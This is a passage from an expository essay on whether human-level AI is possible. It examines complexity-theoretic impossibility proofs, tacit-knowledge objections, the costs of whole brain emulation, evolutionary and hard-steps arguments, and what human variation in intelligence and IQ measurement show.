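In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Guerzhoy identifies a gap in the second step. The learning method only had to work on records of human behaviour, but the strings and labels in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern that a computer could generate quickly. A method that learns well from human behaviour might fail on them, and then the fourth step does not follow. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn *every* pattern of that kind, which computer scientists already accepted.

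The proof uses no facts about people, so we could replace "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" and get an equally good proof that no computer can learn to recognise the photographs in the ImageNet collection. Computers learned to do this in 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out a computer learning to tell whether a picture is darker than medium grey.

General problems often contain easy special cases. Deciding whether a long list of either-or conditions can all be true together is intractable in general, as far as anyone knows, but it is easy if each condition mentions only two items. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it is one of the hard cases. It might be one because people can carry out any procedure, including codes designed so that nobody can predict the output from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people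 use pen and paper for such procedures, and a record that included their working might make the learning easy. He adds that, as with Wolpert's theorem, a method's success depends on whether its assumptions suit the problem, and that the networks that succeeded on ImageNet had assumptions that suited pictures.

His objection seems decisive against the proof, though, as he says, it does not show that human behaviour is easy to learn. But children do learn it, from a tiny sample of what people do. Evolution has prepared their brains for the task, which is a very large advantage, but the theorem was supposed to cover every method, including one that starts with the same advantage.

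Guerzhoy, who lists his reply as a 2026 article in the journal that published the original proof, also argues from evolution. If it were intractable for any physical process to produce creatures that talk as people do, then either the usual assumption about hard problems is false or something fantastically unlikely happened on Earth. This argument addresses a broader claim than the one van Rooij and colleagues make, since evolution did not work from records of human behaviour. It also leaves open the possibility that the unlikely event happened. If our existence depended on such an event, we would find one in our own past however rare they are.

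### Tacit knowledge and the body

An older objection is that much of what people know cannot be put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. Almost everyone who can ride a bicycle stays upright by steering into a fall, but few could give a beginner the formula for how sharply to turn at a given speed, and the beginner could not use it anyway.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used this to attack AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most AI researchers then wanted to give computers facts and rules. Dreyfus replied that common sense is not a collection of facts. People learn how far to stand from a stranger without being told a distance, and they stand closer in a crowded lift or at a noisy party. A programmer could write rules for these exceptions, but the computer would need further rules to decide when each applied, and then rules for applying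 those. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) connects Dreyfus's criticism with the frame problem, which is the difficulty of making a program work out what an action leaves unchanged. Someone who moves a cup knows without thinking that the tea moves with it and that the walls stay the same colour. Dreyfus thought people manage this because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime of practice, which make some things stand out as important before any reasoning begins.

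He was largely right about programs made of hand-written rules. In the 1980s Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense for computers. After 40 years it had 25 million entries and still lacked the common sense of an ordinary adult.

The computer scientist Peter Denning uses Cyc as evidence in his 2026 book *Turing's Mistake*. According to *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, the publisher's account of the book, Denning identifies five areas of tacit knowledge: common sense, everyday dealings with people and things, feelings and perceptions, skilled performance, and culture. A computer can work only on what someone has encoded in physical form, and he argues that tacit knowledge is hard to encode. For example, a virtuoso violinist can't explain to a pupil how she produces her sound, so nobody can encode that skill for a machine.

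But something can be encoded even if nobody can describe it. The violinist's skill is already physically encoded in her nerves and muscles, and sensors can record her movements and the sounds she makes. Learning systems use such records, or their own practice, instead of instructions. People recognise faces without being able to say how, and networks learned to do the same from labelled photographs. Strong Go players often choose a move because it feels right. The AI researcher Varoquaux points out that in 2017 the best players began learning previously unknown moves from a learning system.

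Machines can learn physical skills too. In 2023 a program called Swift, which had learned mainly by trial and error in simulation, flew a real drone against three champion pilots and won 15 of 25 races. Denning himself expects neural networks to develop tacit knowledge of their own that people cannot understand. He is a little unfair to Turing, who suggested in 1950 that it might be best to give a machine good sense organs and then teach it like a child.

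Denning adds that a robot could not know how a musician feels while playing. That may be true, but it concerns consciousness, and a robot might play well without feeling anything.

Getting the right experience is a more serious difficulty. Much of what people do leaves no written record, and what they write can differ from what they do. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) mentions an experiment in which people decided whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and their choices in virtual reality were dramatically different from their written answers. A machine that learned only from text would miss such differences unless someone had written about them. Landgrebe and Smith go further and say that nobody could ever supply suitable training data for unconscious practical skills. Swift is a counterexample for one such skill, since it generated most of its data by practising.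 But its task was narrow, and the human pilots coped better with changes in the lighting and could fly on after a crash.

It is uncertain how much of this experience requires a body. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two, but she learned language through touch and earned a degree, so a mind can develop with much less sensory information than most people get. She could still move, handle things and feel other people's responses, though. If a machine needs to do the same, it could use a robot body, as Chalmers suggests, but it would then have to learn at the speed of real events.

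By the 1990s Dreyfus was also considering neural networks. He accepted that they need no written rules, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared our needs and our kind of body. He told a story about an army network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks among trees in photographs. It had actually learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the pictures with tanks were taken in different weather from those without. The story may be a legend, but real networks have made similar mistakes. A machine with different needs might generalise from different similarities, and might learn a great deal while still misunderstanding us in ways that no person would.

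Copying the violinist's brain would avoid much of this problem, because the copy would already have her skill and her sense of what matters.

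## What copying a brain or repeating evolution would take

Engineers could copy the violinist's brain without understanding how it works. They could also imitate evolution, breeding programs by variation and selection until one of them was intelligent. Brains exist and evolution produced them, so each route starts from something known to work, though people may not be able to follow either one.

### Scanning, reconstruction and simulation

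Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain into a computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as an emulation only if it behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate her style well, but if a friend asked about a childhood holiday she never wrote about, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

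Scanning destroys the brain. After death, technicians treat it with chemicals that hold everything in place, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres across) and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. To reconstruct the wiring, software lines up the pictures and follows each nerve fibre from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To simulate the brain, programmers write an equation for each neuron and each synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. They connect the equations according to the map and feed in signals from real or simulated senses.

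The work of mapping a brain grows with its size. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. Imaging it would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Checking the tracing by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. A human brain has nearly 3,000 times the volume, so at the same speed the imaging alone would take almost 300,000 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that the images would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives.

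Costs are falling, though. The same report estimates that reconstructing each neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on baby zebrafish. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are much longer and more tangled than a baby fish's. But software now makes far fewer tracing errors than it did a few years ago, and fixed tissue does not have to be kept alive during imaging. No known physical limit prevents a complete human connectome.

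### The brain's computing speed

Bekenstein's bound does not determine how much of a brain's detail a simulation could ignore. If the signals between neurons are mostly what matters, we can roughly estimate the computing speed needed from only three numbers. Computing speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a machine does per second.

Neurons signal to each other mainly with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, it pushes the next neuron slightly towards firing or away from it. A program can imitate this with a little arithmetic, such as multiplying by the strength of the synapse and adding the result to a running total. Suppose that:

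- the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, or a hundred trillion;
- an average neuron fires once a second, so each synapse handles one spike a second;
- each spike at each synapse takes ten operations to imitate.

10¹⁴ × 1 × 10 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

Nobody knows any of these numbers precisely. If neurons fire only once every ten seconds and each spike takes one operation, the total drops to 10¹³ operations per second. If there are ten times as many synapses and each spike takes a hundred operations, the total rises to 10¹⁷.

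In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) reached the same range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, by this kind of reasoning. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared the result with those of three other methods, including one based on the energy that computation requires. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where he worked, he judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, and unlikely that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

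His question was how fast a computer must be to match what the brain can do, by whatever method. A copy of a particular brain might need more, because it has to follow that brain's own workings. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, list the cost of simulating one neuron at several levels of detail. Multiplying by 86 billion neurons gives the cost for a brain:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s per human brain |
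|---|---|---|
| Very simple | 1,000 | about 10¹⁴ |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |
| Divided into many parts, each with its own voltage | 1.2–12 billion | about 10²⁰–10²¹ |

Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a 2025 AI chip, does about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on low-precision numbers. One chip is therefore fast enough for the middle estimate, and forty would reach the top of Carlsmith's range.

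Memory is a tighter limit than processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in a simulated mouse brain needs 15–30 kilobytes, or one to two terabytes for the whole brain. A Blackwell Ultra is fast enough to run such a simulation but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. If human neurons need the same amount, simulating a human brain would take between 4,500 and 9,000 of these chips, all exchanging signals many times a second. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* compared brains and computers by how fast they pass messages internally rather than by how fast they do arithmetic. It estimated that the brain's speed is somewhere between roughly equal to that of Sequoia, a leading supercomputer, and about thirty times greater.

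Several AI companies own far more than 9,000 chips, so they could simulate a network the size of a human brain with fairly simple neurons. Research groups have already run test networks close to that size. But nobody has a complete wiring map of a human brain, so the groups had to fill in most of the connections from statistics, and nobody expected the networks to be able to converse.

### Worms, flies and a cubic millimetre of mouse

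The best evidence that computing speed is not the main obstacle comes from *C. elegans*, a worm with roughly 300 neurons. Biologists published its connectome, a map of the connections between its neurons, in 1986 after about fifteen years of work. Simulating those neurons with realistic electrical behaviour would take about 300 × 1.2 million = 3.6 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. An ordinary home computer could manage that by about 2000, but nobody has emulated the worm in the forty years since the connectome was published.

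A connectome shows where the synapses are, but not how strong each one is or how each neuron responds to its input. Electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules that determine these properties. Worm neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they do not touch, and wiring diagrams omit those links. In 2023 a group led by Francesco Randi used light to switch on neurons one at a time while recording the others, and measured the effect for 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not flow as expected from the connectome. Nobody has recorded the activity of more than about half of one worm's neurons at once, and pooling data from many worms is risky because as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

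The most complete attempt so far is BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers published in 2024. It simulates 136 neurons in fine detail, including 14 kinds of channels that let electric charge in and out of cells, and connects them to a virtual body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. Its makers could not measure the strengths of the synapses, so they adjusted those strengths until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The model covers fewer than half of the worm's neurons and only this kind of behaviour, whereas a real worm also sleeps and learns to avoid smells it has encountered alongside something harmful. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that no worm simulation yet includes neuropeptides, a large family of signalling chemicals that the animal relies on heavily.

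Another group trained neural networks to predict a worm's brain activity from past recordings, without modeling the biology. With data from 284 worms, the networks could predict about 20 seconds ahead. Predicting two minutes ahead would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Fruit flies have around 140,000 brain neurons, and researchers now have complete connectomes for them. Models built from these maps have correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. In 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, the company connected a model of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses to a virtual fly, which showed several kinds of behaviour.

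One of the company's advisers, Kenneth Hayworth, had told it not to make that claim without very good evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports his complaint and the company's admission that it could not trace the neurons that drive the muscles because nobody had scanned the fly's body. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, objected that the virtual body already contained the pattern of a fly's walk, so even a noisy, badly timed signal from the brain model would produce a step.

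A preprint two weeks later showed how serious this problem is. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how researchers got a neural network built on the connectome of a worm, which has no legs, to control the body of a virtual fly. Plausible walking is therefore almost no evidence that the network behind it works like a fly's brain. Better evidence would be a model that responds as a real fly does when researchers silence a particular neuron or test a situation they didn't use to build the model.

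Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre of the part that handles vision, about 0.2% of the whole brain. It contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and researchers have checked only a small fraction of the tracing. The largest human piece is about the same size, or 0.00007% of a human brain. Researchers identified about 16,000 cells in it and have fully checked 104 neurons.

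Recording from living brains may remain harder than mapping dead ones. The best methods follow about a million neurons at once in a mouse, or about 1% of its brain, and physical limits may prevent anyone from ever recording them all. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to use small animals, in which researchers can measure nearly everything, to learn how to work out a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules. Nobody yet knows whether this will succeed, but if it does, a sufficiently detailed scan of a dead brain might be enough to copy it.

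The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is "likely a few decades away". Chalmers was less optimistic, guessing that good simulations of cells and their connections would take until the end of the century. Neither estimate is extrapolated from a measured trend. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so more money and staff could change the pace a great deal.

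### The argument from evolution

The alternative to copying a brain is to repeat what evolution did when it produced human intelligence without planning. Chalmers argues that people, who can plan, should in principle be able to do the same thing much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar argument since the 1970s and compared it with flight. Birds, bats and insects flew long before people did, which showed that something heavier than air could stay up.

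Chalmers lists several ways to resist his argument. Evolution might have had supernatural help, or it might have depended on a history too complicated to repeat or on an enormous amount of luck. He therefore restates the first premise as the claim that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so that anyone who thinks evolution needed extraordinary luck has to reject the premise openly. The restatement is not evidence that luck played a small part.

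Shulman and Bostrom found two different arguments here. One is that engineers could rerun evolution on computers. To see what this would take, they estimated how many neurons evolution had to work with. The world holds about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, and they multiplied by ten to allow for other animals. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so a computer that replayed their history in one year would have to run a billion times faster than life. With very simple neurons, the calculation is:

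10²⁵ neurons × 10³ FLOP/s × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP/s

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating the evolution of nervous systems in a year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the neuron models are. The fastest supercomputer of 2025 reached just under 2 × 10¹⁸. If computers improve tenfold every 6.7 years, as they assumed, it would take about 125 years to reach 10³⁷, which is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

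An engineer selecting programs for intelligence could avoid much of this effort. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as resistance to parasites, and it often worked against larger brains because they use more food and take longer to grow. Mutations that had already proved fatal countless times also kept recurring. The engineer could instead select programs using a series of steadily harder intelligence tests. Shulman and Bostrom thought the savings might be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. Savings of 10²⁵ would reduce the requirement calculated above to 10¹² FLOP/s, which is within the power of a laptop, but with savings of 10⁵ it would remain far out of reach. The argument is therefore inconclusive without a much better estimate of the savings.

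The other argument is that if a blind process produced intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so clever engineers will probably solve it by some method of their own, without rerunning evolution. This tacitly assumes that evolution did not need extraordinary luck.

### Why observers always find that intelligence evolved

Shulman and Bostrom object that we could not have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence never evolved. Every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however rarely that happens. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observations can be made only where observers exist.

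Suppose the universe contains 10¹⁵ planets suitable for life, and we initially consider two hypotheses equally likely. On the first, intelligence arises on 1 planet in 10, which makes 10¹⁴ civilisations. On the second, it arises on 1 in a trillion, which makes 1,000 civilisations.

An outside astronomer who picked one planet at random and found a civilisation there would have overwhelming evidence that intelligence is common. The chance of such a find is one in ten if intelligence arises on a tenth of planets, and one in a trillion if it arises on a trillionth of them, so the find would favour the first hypothesis by a hundred billion to one. But we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence arose, so the Earth is not a random pick.

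Philosophers disagree about how an observer in one of these universes should reason. According to the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist. In both universes, every observer finds that intelligence evolved on their planet. This observation is equally certain under both hypotheses, so it doesn't favor either one.

Under the *self-indication assumption*, our existence also favours hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. The first universe has a hundred billion times as many civilisations as the second, so we should think it a hundred billion times as likely.

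| | Intelligence on 1 planet in 10 | Intelligence on 1 planet in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of civilisations | 10¹⁴ | 1,000 |
| Share that find intelligence evolved on their own planet | 100% | 100% |
| Probability under self-sampling | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under self-sampling and self-indication | 99.999999999% | 0.000000001% |

Self-sampling gives this result only if the universe is large. If there were only ten suitable planets, the second hypothesis would make it almost certain that no observers existed, so the existence of any observers would be strong evidence against it.

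Both assumptions have strange consequences. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. If you wake up in one of the rooms and use self-sampling alone, heads and tails are equally likely until you see the number on your door. If it is 7, heads becomes a hundred times as likely as tails, although the coin was fair and landed before you existed. If you add self-indication, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads before you look, and seeing a 7 makes the odds even.

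That may seem to favour self-indication, but the assumption can also overwhelm almost any evidence. Suppose biologists found evidence that made it a trillion trillion times as likely that intelligence arises on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Someone who accepted self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the biologists had been misled. The assumption also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, if we initially give that idea any chance at all. Someone who finds these results absurd has to judge the difficulty of evolving intelligence from other evidence.

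The selection effect weakens only the step from "evolution did it" to "engineers should not find it too hard". It doesn't affect whether intelligence is physically possible, because even if intelligence arises on only one planet in a trillion, one example is enough to show that it can exist. It doesn't affect the copying route either. Evolution may have needed luck to find the design of the brain, but someone who scans a finished brain doesn't have to find it again.

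### Crows and octopuses

The bias covers only what observers need to exist. We would be here whether or not bats could find their way by echoes, so their echolocation is evidence about how readily that ability evolves. If echolocation evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers like us, and we start out thinking the two equally likely, then under self-sampling, finding it on Earth makes the second a hundred times as likely as the first. The same reasoning applies to intelligence that evolved outside our own line of ancestors. Biologists use the term convergent evolution for separate lineages evolving the same kind of trait.

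The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, and earthworms also descend from it. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, with about 500 million neurons, most of them in the arms. They remember, they signal to one another by changing their appearance, and some carry coconut shells to hide in.

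Humans and birds last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago. In 2002 a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a small bucket of food out of a tube, though nobody had trained her to. Wild crows of her species make tools from twigs and leaves. Their brains weigh only a few grams and are laid out quite differently from ours.

Evolution got from a very simple nervous system to learning, memory and tool use more than once, so that part of the path does not seem to have been extremely hard. These cases cover less of the path than Moravec hoped, however. The shared ancestor already had nerve cells, which could have taken a great deal of luck to evolve. It may also have had some less obvious advantage. For example, eyes evolved separately in many animals, but they all use light-sensitive proteins from one family and some of the same controlling genes,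 which a common ancestor already had.

In slides for a talk on the subject, Shulman set out three ways to read the animal evidence. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a starting point like that of crows or chimpanzees, there may be a very hard step between such animals and humans, or the common ancestor may, by luck, have had an unusually good kind of nervous system to build on. The evidence from crows and octopuses doesn't show which reading is right.

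No other species has reached our level of intelligence, but this may be because the first species to get there prevents the rest from following, rather than because the final step is hard. People now occupy almost every part of the world where another toolmaker might have arisen, and every other human species, including the Neanderthals, is extinct. If the first species does block the rest, civilisations would usually find themselves alone on their planets even with an easy final step.

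### The timing of evolution

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from how late we appeared that evolution typically needs far longer than the sun's lifetime to produce a species like ours, and that we are probably one of the rare successes. He saw no reason why the typical time should be close to the lifetime of a star, since it might be anything from a million years to far longer than the age of the universe. If it were much shorter than the Earth's habitable period, intelligence should have appeared early, but it took more than four billion years and had perhaps one billion left. A typical time close to the sun's lifetime would also fit this timing, but Carter thought that coincidence less likely than an enormously long typical time.

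The physicist Brandon Carter pictured the evolution of intelligence as including a small number of "hard steps", each usually taking longer than the whole habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the consequences with someone who has one hour to open five locks by trying combinations at random. The easiest lock takes 36 seconds on average and the hardest takes 100 hours, and you hear only about the people who open all five in time. In those rare successes, the hard locks all take about the same time, roughly 15 to 20 minutes each, so you can't tell from the times whether a lock would normally take ten hours or a million years.

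How long a hard step took therefore says nothing about how hard it was, but the time left over at the end is a clue to how many there were. The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period *T*, the share that have succeeded by time *t* is

(t / T)ⁿ

If the Earth took 4.4 billion years to produce intelligence, out of 5.5 billion available, it used four-fifths of its time. With one hard step, 80% of successful planets would finish at least this early. With seven, 21% would, and with fifty, only about one in 70,000. There were probably fewer than ten hard steps, with ordinary evolution accounting for the other steps. This counts against the idea that a long series of lucky accidents pushed our ancestors towards intelligence at every stage.

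The model also limits when the steps could have happened. If there were five and the last has only just finished, the other four would fall at random over the previous 4.4 billion years. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago, and the chance that one of the four fell within that time is about 1 in 180. So probably at most one hard step lies between the common ancestor and us. That step could still be extremely improbable, because the model limits how many hard steps are likely in that period, not how difficult each one is.

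In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), which *Science Advances* published in February 2025, Dan Mills and his colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They propose two other explanations for why a breakthrough such as the origin of complex cells seems to have happened only once. It may have happened several times, but the later versions may have lost out to the first or died out without leaving a trace.

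The other explanation is that the Earth could not have supported people much earlier. For roughly the first half of its history, the air contained almost no oxygen, and there was probably not enough for large, active animals until the last 10% or so. If this explanation is right, our late arrival is no sign of improbable steps, and Carter was wrong to treat the pace of evolution as unrelated to the age of the planet. Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent life may be more likely to exist on other planets* quotes Mills as telling Reuters that "hard steps may not actually exist".

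He hedged his claim with "may", and the paper offers an alternative without proving it. The oxygen came from microbes with a kind of photosynthesis that, as far as anyone can tell, evolved only once. If its evolution was unlikely, the slow changes in the air still depended on a hard step.

The dates are also uncertain enough to change the result. According to the paper's estimates, reprinted in Cowing (2025), *A Reassessment Of The "hard-steps" Model For The Evolution Of Intelligent Life*, Earth became habitable between 4.5 and 3.9 billion years ago and will stay so for another 0.5 to 1.5 billion years. Depending on the dates chosen, between 10% and 48% of successful planets would get through seven hard steps as early as we did.

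Astronomers may eventually be able to test whether there were hard steps in evolution. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about deep-space research, if there were none, telescopes should find planets with every kind of atmosphere Earth has had, from its early oxygen-free air to today's. If many old, suitable planets had no oxygen, that would suggest a hard step before it appeared. But the steps most relevant to engineers probably came after the first nervous systems, and oxygen in a planet's air would not show whether thinking life had evolved there.

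## What differences between people show

An engineer who copied a brain, or reran evolution until something like one appeared, would have a mind about as able as ours. People who expect machines to go much further often point to how much one person differs from another. The variation argument usually takes this form:

1. Human brains are nearly alike.
2. Even so, some people can do far more with theirs than others can.
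3. Small changes to a brain must therefore make a large difference to what it can do.
4. It would be a strange coincidence if the ablest person who ever lived had already used up all the changes that help.
5. So minds much abler than any person's are possible.

People often also conclude from the same premises that designing a genius should be barely harder than designing an ordinary mind, and that a machine that matches the least capable people will soon overtake the most capable. Both conclusions could be false even if much more capable minds are physically possible.

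### From the village idiot to Einstein

The best-known picture of human variation in intelligence comes from *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wrote that in everyday life we imagine intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He drew a different line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and the rest extending to the right of Einstein. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, and Yudkowsky thought that any differences in design between them were tiny compared with those between either of them and a chimpanzee.

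When Yudkowsky showed this diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Anna Salamon, commenting on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay first appeared, pointed out that the line could measure either how much design work a mind requires or what a mind can accomplish, such as new technology. People are obviously close together on the first measure, but on the second, Einstein may well be further from the village idiot than the village idiot is from a chimpanzee.

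Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but doubted that the two pictures would differ so much. On a scale that counted how often someone had invented general relativity, Einstein would score one and nearly everybody else zero, which would tell us little about their minds. He also imagined a virus that killed so many of the most able people that the whole curve moved down by one standard deviation. He thought the next generation would still have physicists, some of whom would have managed a McDonald's in our world. Universities would pick them out early and train them because they would now be the best available.

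The story is plausible, but it weakens the second premise of the variation argument. If society magnifies small differences by giving the most interesting work to whoever ranks highest, the gap in achievement between Einstein and a janitor exaggerates the gap in ability. Humans also provide no evidence about the right-hand part of the line. Yudkowsky's examples of minds there, such as a brain the size of Jupiter, came from science fiction, and he admitted that arguing from fiction is a fallacy.

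People also often cite stories about the mathematician John von Neumann as evidence. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) collects several. The physicist Enrico Fermi told a former student that von Neumann was faster at thinking than Fermi by as much as Fermi was faster than the student. Eugene Wigner, who knew Einstein well, said he had met nobody with a mind as quick as von Neumann's. Herman Goldstine once asked von Neumann how *A Tale of Two Cities* began, and von Neumann recited it for ten or fifteen minutes until Goldstine stopped him.

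These anecdotes come from admirers, and people seldom retell the occasions when a famous man was no quicker than anyone else. The stories do suggest that some exceptionally able people found von Neumann clearly more able than themselves, at least in speed and memory, but they can't show by how much.

### What an IQ score measures

An IQ score also can't show how large the difference in ability between two people is, because it is a rank. Similarly, the finishing order of a marathon doesn't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour.

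"Twice as intelligent" therefore has no meaning on the IQ scale. If psychologists had chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, people who now score 140 and 70 would score about 767 and 300, and the ratio of their scores would be more than two and a half instead of two.

The scale also runs out. If scores followed the bell curve exactly, the world's 8 billion people would include roughly these numbers at the top:

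| Distance above the mean | IQ | How rare | People alive at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 SD | 145 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| +4 SD | 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 |
| +5 SD | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| +6 SD | 190 | 1 in a billion | 8 |

The top rank falls near +6.3 SD, or an IQ of about 195. A machine that outscored everyone would rank first, but the scale could not show whether it was slightly or vastly better than the runner-up.

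In practice, IQ tests become unreliable well before that. Test makers usually set their scores by testing a few thousand people, of whom only a handful reach +3 SD. Tests also have ceilings, so they can't distinguish between people who answer every question correctly. Lubinski and Benbow (1994) observed that a third of the IQ range lies within the top 1% of people, from about 137 to beyond 200 on a scale with a standard deviation of 16. But only about one person in five billion should reach 200 on that scale. Many reported scores this high come from an older method for children, which divided mental age by actual age, so that a six-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old got 200. Such a score doesn't show how the child would later compare with other adults.

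Some abilities have natural units, so we can calculate how many times better one person does than another, but the ratio depends heavily on what we count. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study in which the most productive scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for students, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. David Wechsler, who later devised widely used IQ tests for adults, found much smaller ratios in 1935 when he compared the best and worst of a thousand people at tasks such as running and remembering digits. The best seldom did more than about three times as well. The large ratios come mostly from finished work, which depends on training, effort, colleagues and luck as well as ability.

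### The Flynn effect

People have been getting more answers right on intelligence tests, so test makers have to revise their scoring regularly. This rise, called the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn, reached as much as 30 IQ points in some cases over about a century. It also appeared among Finnish army conscripts, whose test results are graded from 1 to 9. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, reports that the average grade was 5.05 for men born in 1962 and had risen to 5.87 by the mid-1990s, when the army apparently reset the scale. That is a gain of about 6 IQ points between men born some thirteen years apart.

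If we took a 30-point gain at face value, the average person of a century ago would score about 70 today, lower than 98% of us. Flynn did not believe our great-grandparents were so limited. He thought they reasoned about the concrete things around them, whereas we have learned to handle the abstractions and hypothetical cases that many test questions require. The gains were much larger on some kinds of question than on others. American adults in 1900 had averaged about seven years of school. People have also grown taller as their diet improved, by about as many standard deviations as test scores rose. In Norway, scores began to fall among men born after the mid-1970s. Both the rise and the fall show up between brothers in the same family, so changes in which families have children cannot be the main cause.

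Genes still matter a great deal among people who grow up in similar conditions. Hsu gives a correlation of 0.77 between the IQs of identical twins raised apart, against 0.05 for unrelated children raised in the same family. But these studies include few children who were starved or kept out of school, so we can't tell from them how much such conditions would change a score. The Flynn effect shows that test scores can differ enormously between groups whose brains have almost the same design. Part of the gap used in the variation argument therefore comes from what people have been taught, rather than from small differences in their brains.

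### Whether differences at the top matter

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth tested whether more ability still helps above a certain level, or whether a person in the top 1% already has all the ability anyone can use. Julian Stanley began the study at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, and it grew to more than 6,000 people in five groups (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001). Ordinary school tests are too easy to distinguish between the most able children, so the researchers gave children of about twelve the SAT, an exam meant for applicants to American universities. A twelve-year-old who does well on it usually has to work out methods she hasn't been taught. The researchers then followed the high scorers into middle age.

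*Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) studied 1,975 people who had scored in the top 1% in mathematics for their age. It compared how well the top quarter of this group, about one person in 400, and the bottom quarter did in life. Wai and colleagues note that in an earlier ten-year comparison, the top quarter did substantially better on more than 90% of 37 measures of educational success. The difference persisted, and Hsu, reviewing the later results, reports that the top quarter were much more likely to earn a doctorate, publish, take out a patent or get a permanent post at a research university.

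Results for even rarer scores are harder to interpret. In *When lightning strikes twice*, Makel and colleagues (2016) followed 259 people whom Duke University had identified in childhood as having abilities equivalent to an IQ of 160 or more. By the age of 40, 37% had doctorates, 9% held patents and 4.3% had tenure at a research-intensive university. But according to *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females*, 4.1% of the people in two much less selective groups from the Johns Hopkins study had tenure at a major research university about four decades after their tests. The comparison is rough because the Duke group was younger and the definitions differ, but tenure alone doesn't show a large advantage for people with the rarer scores.

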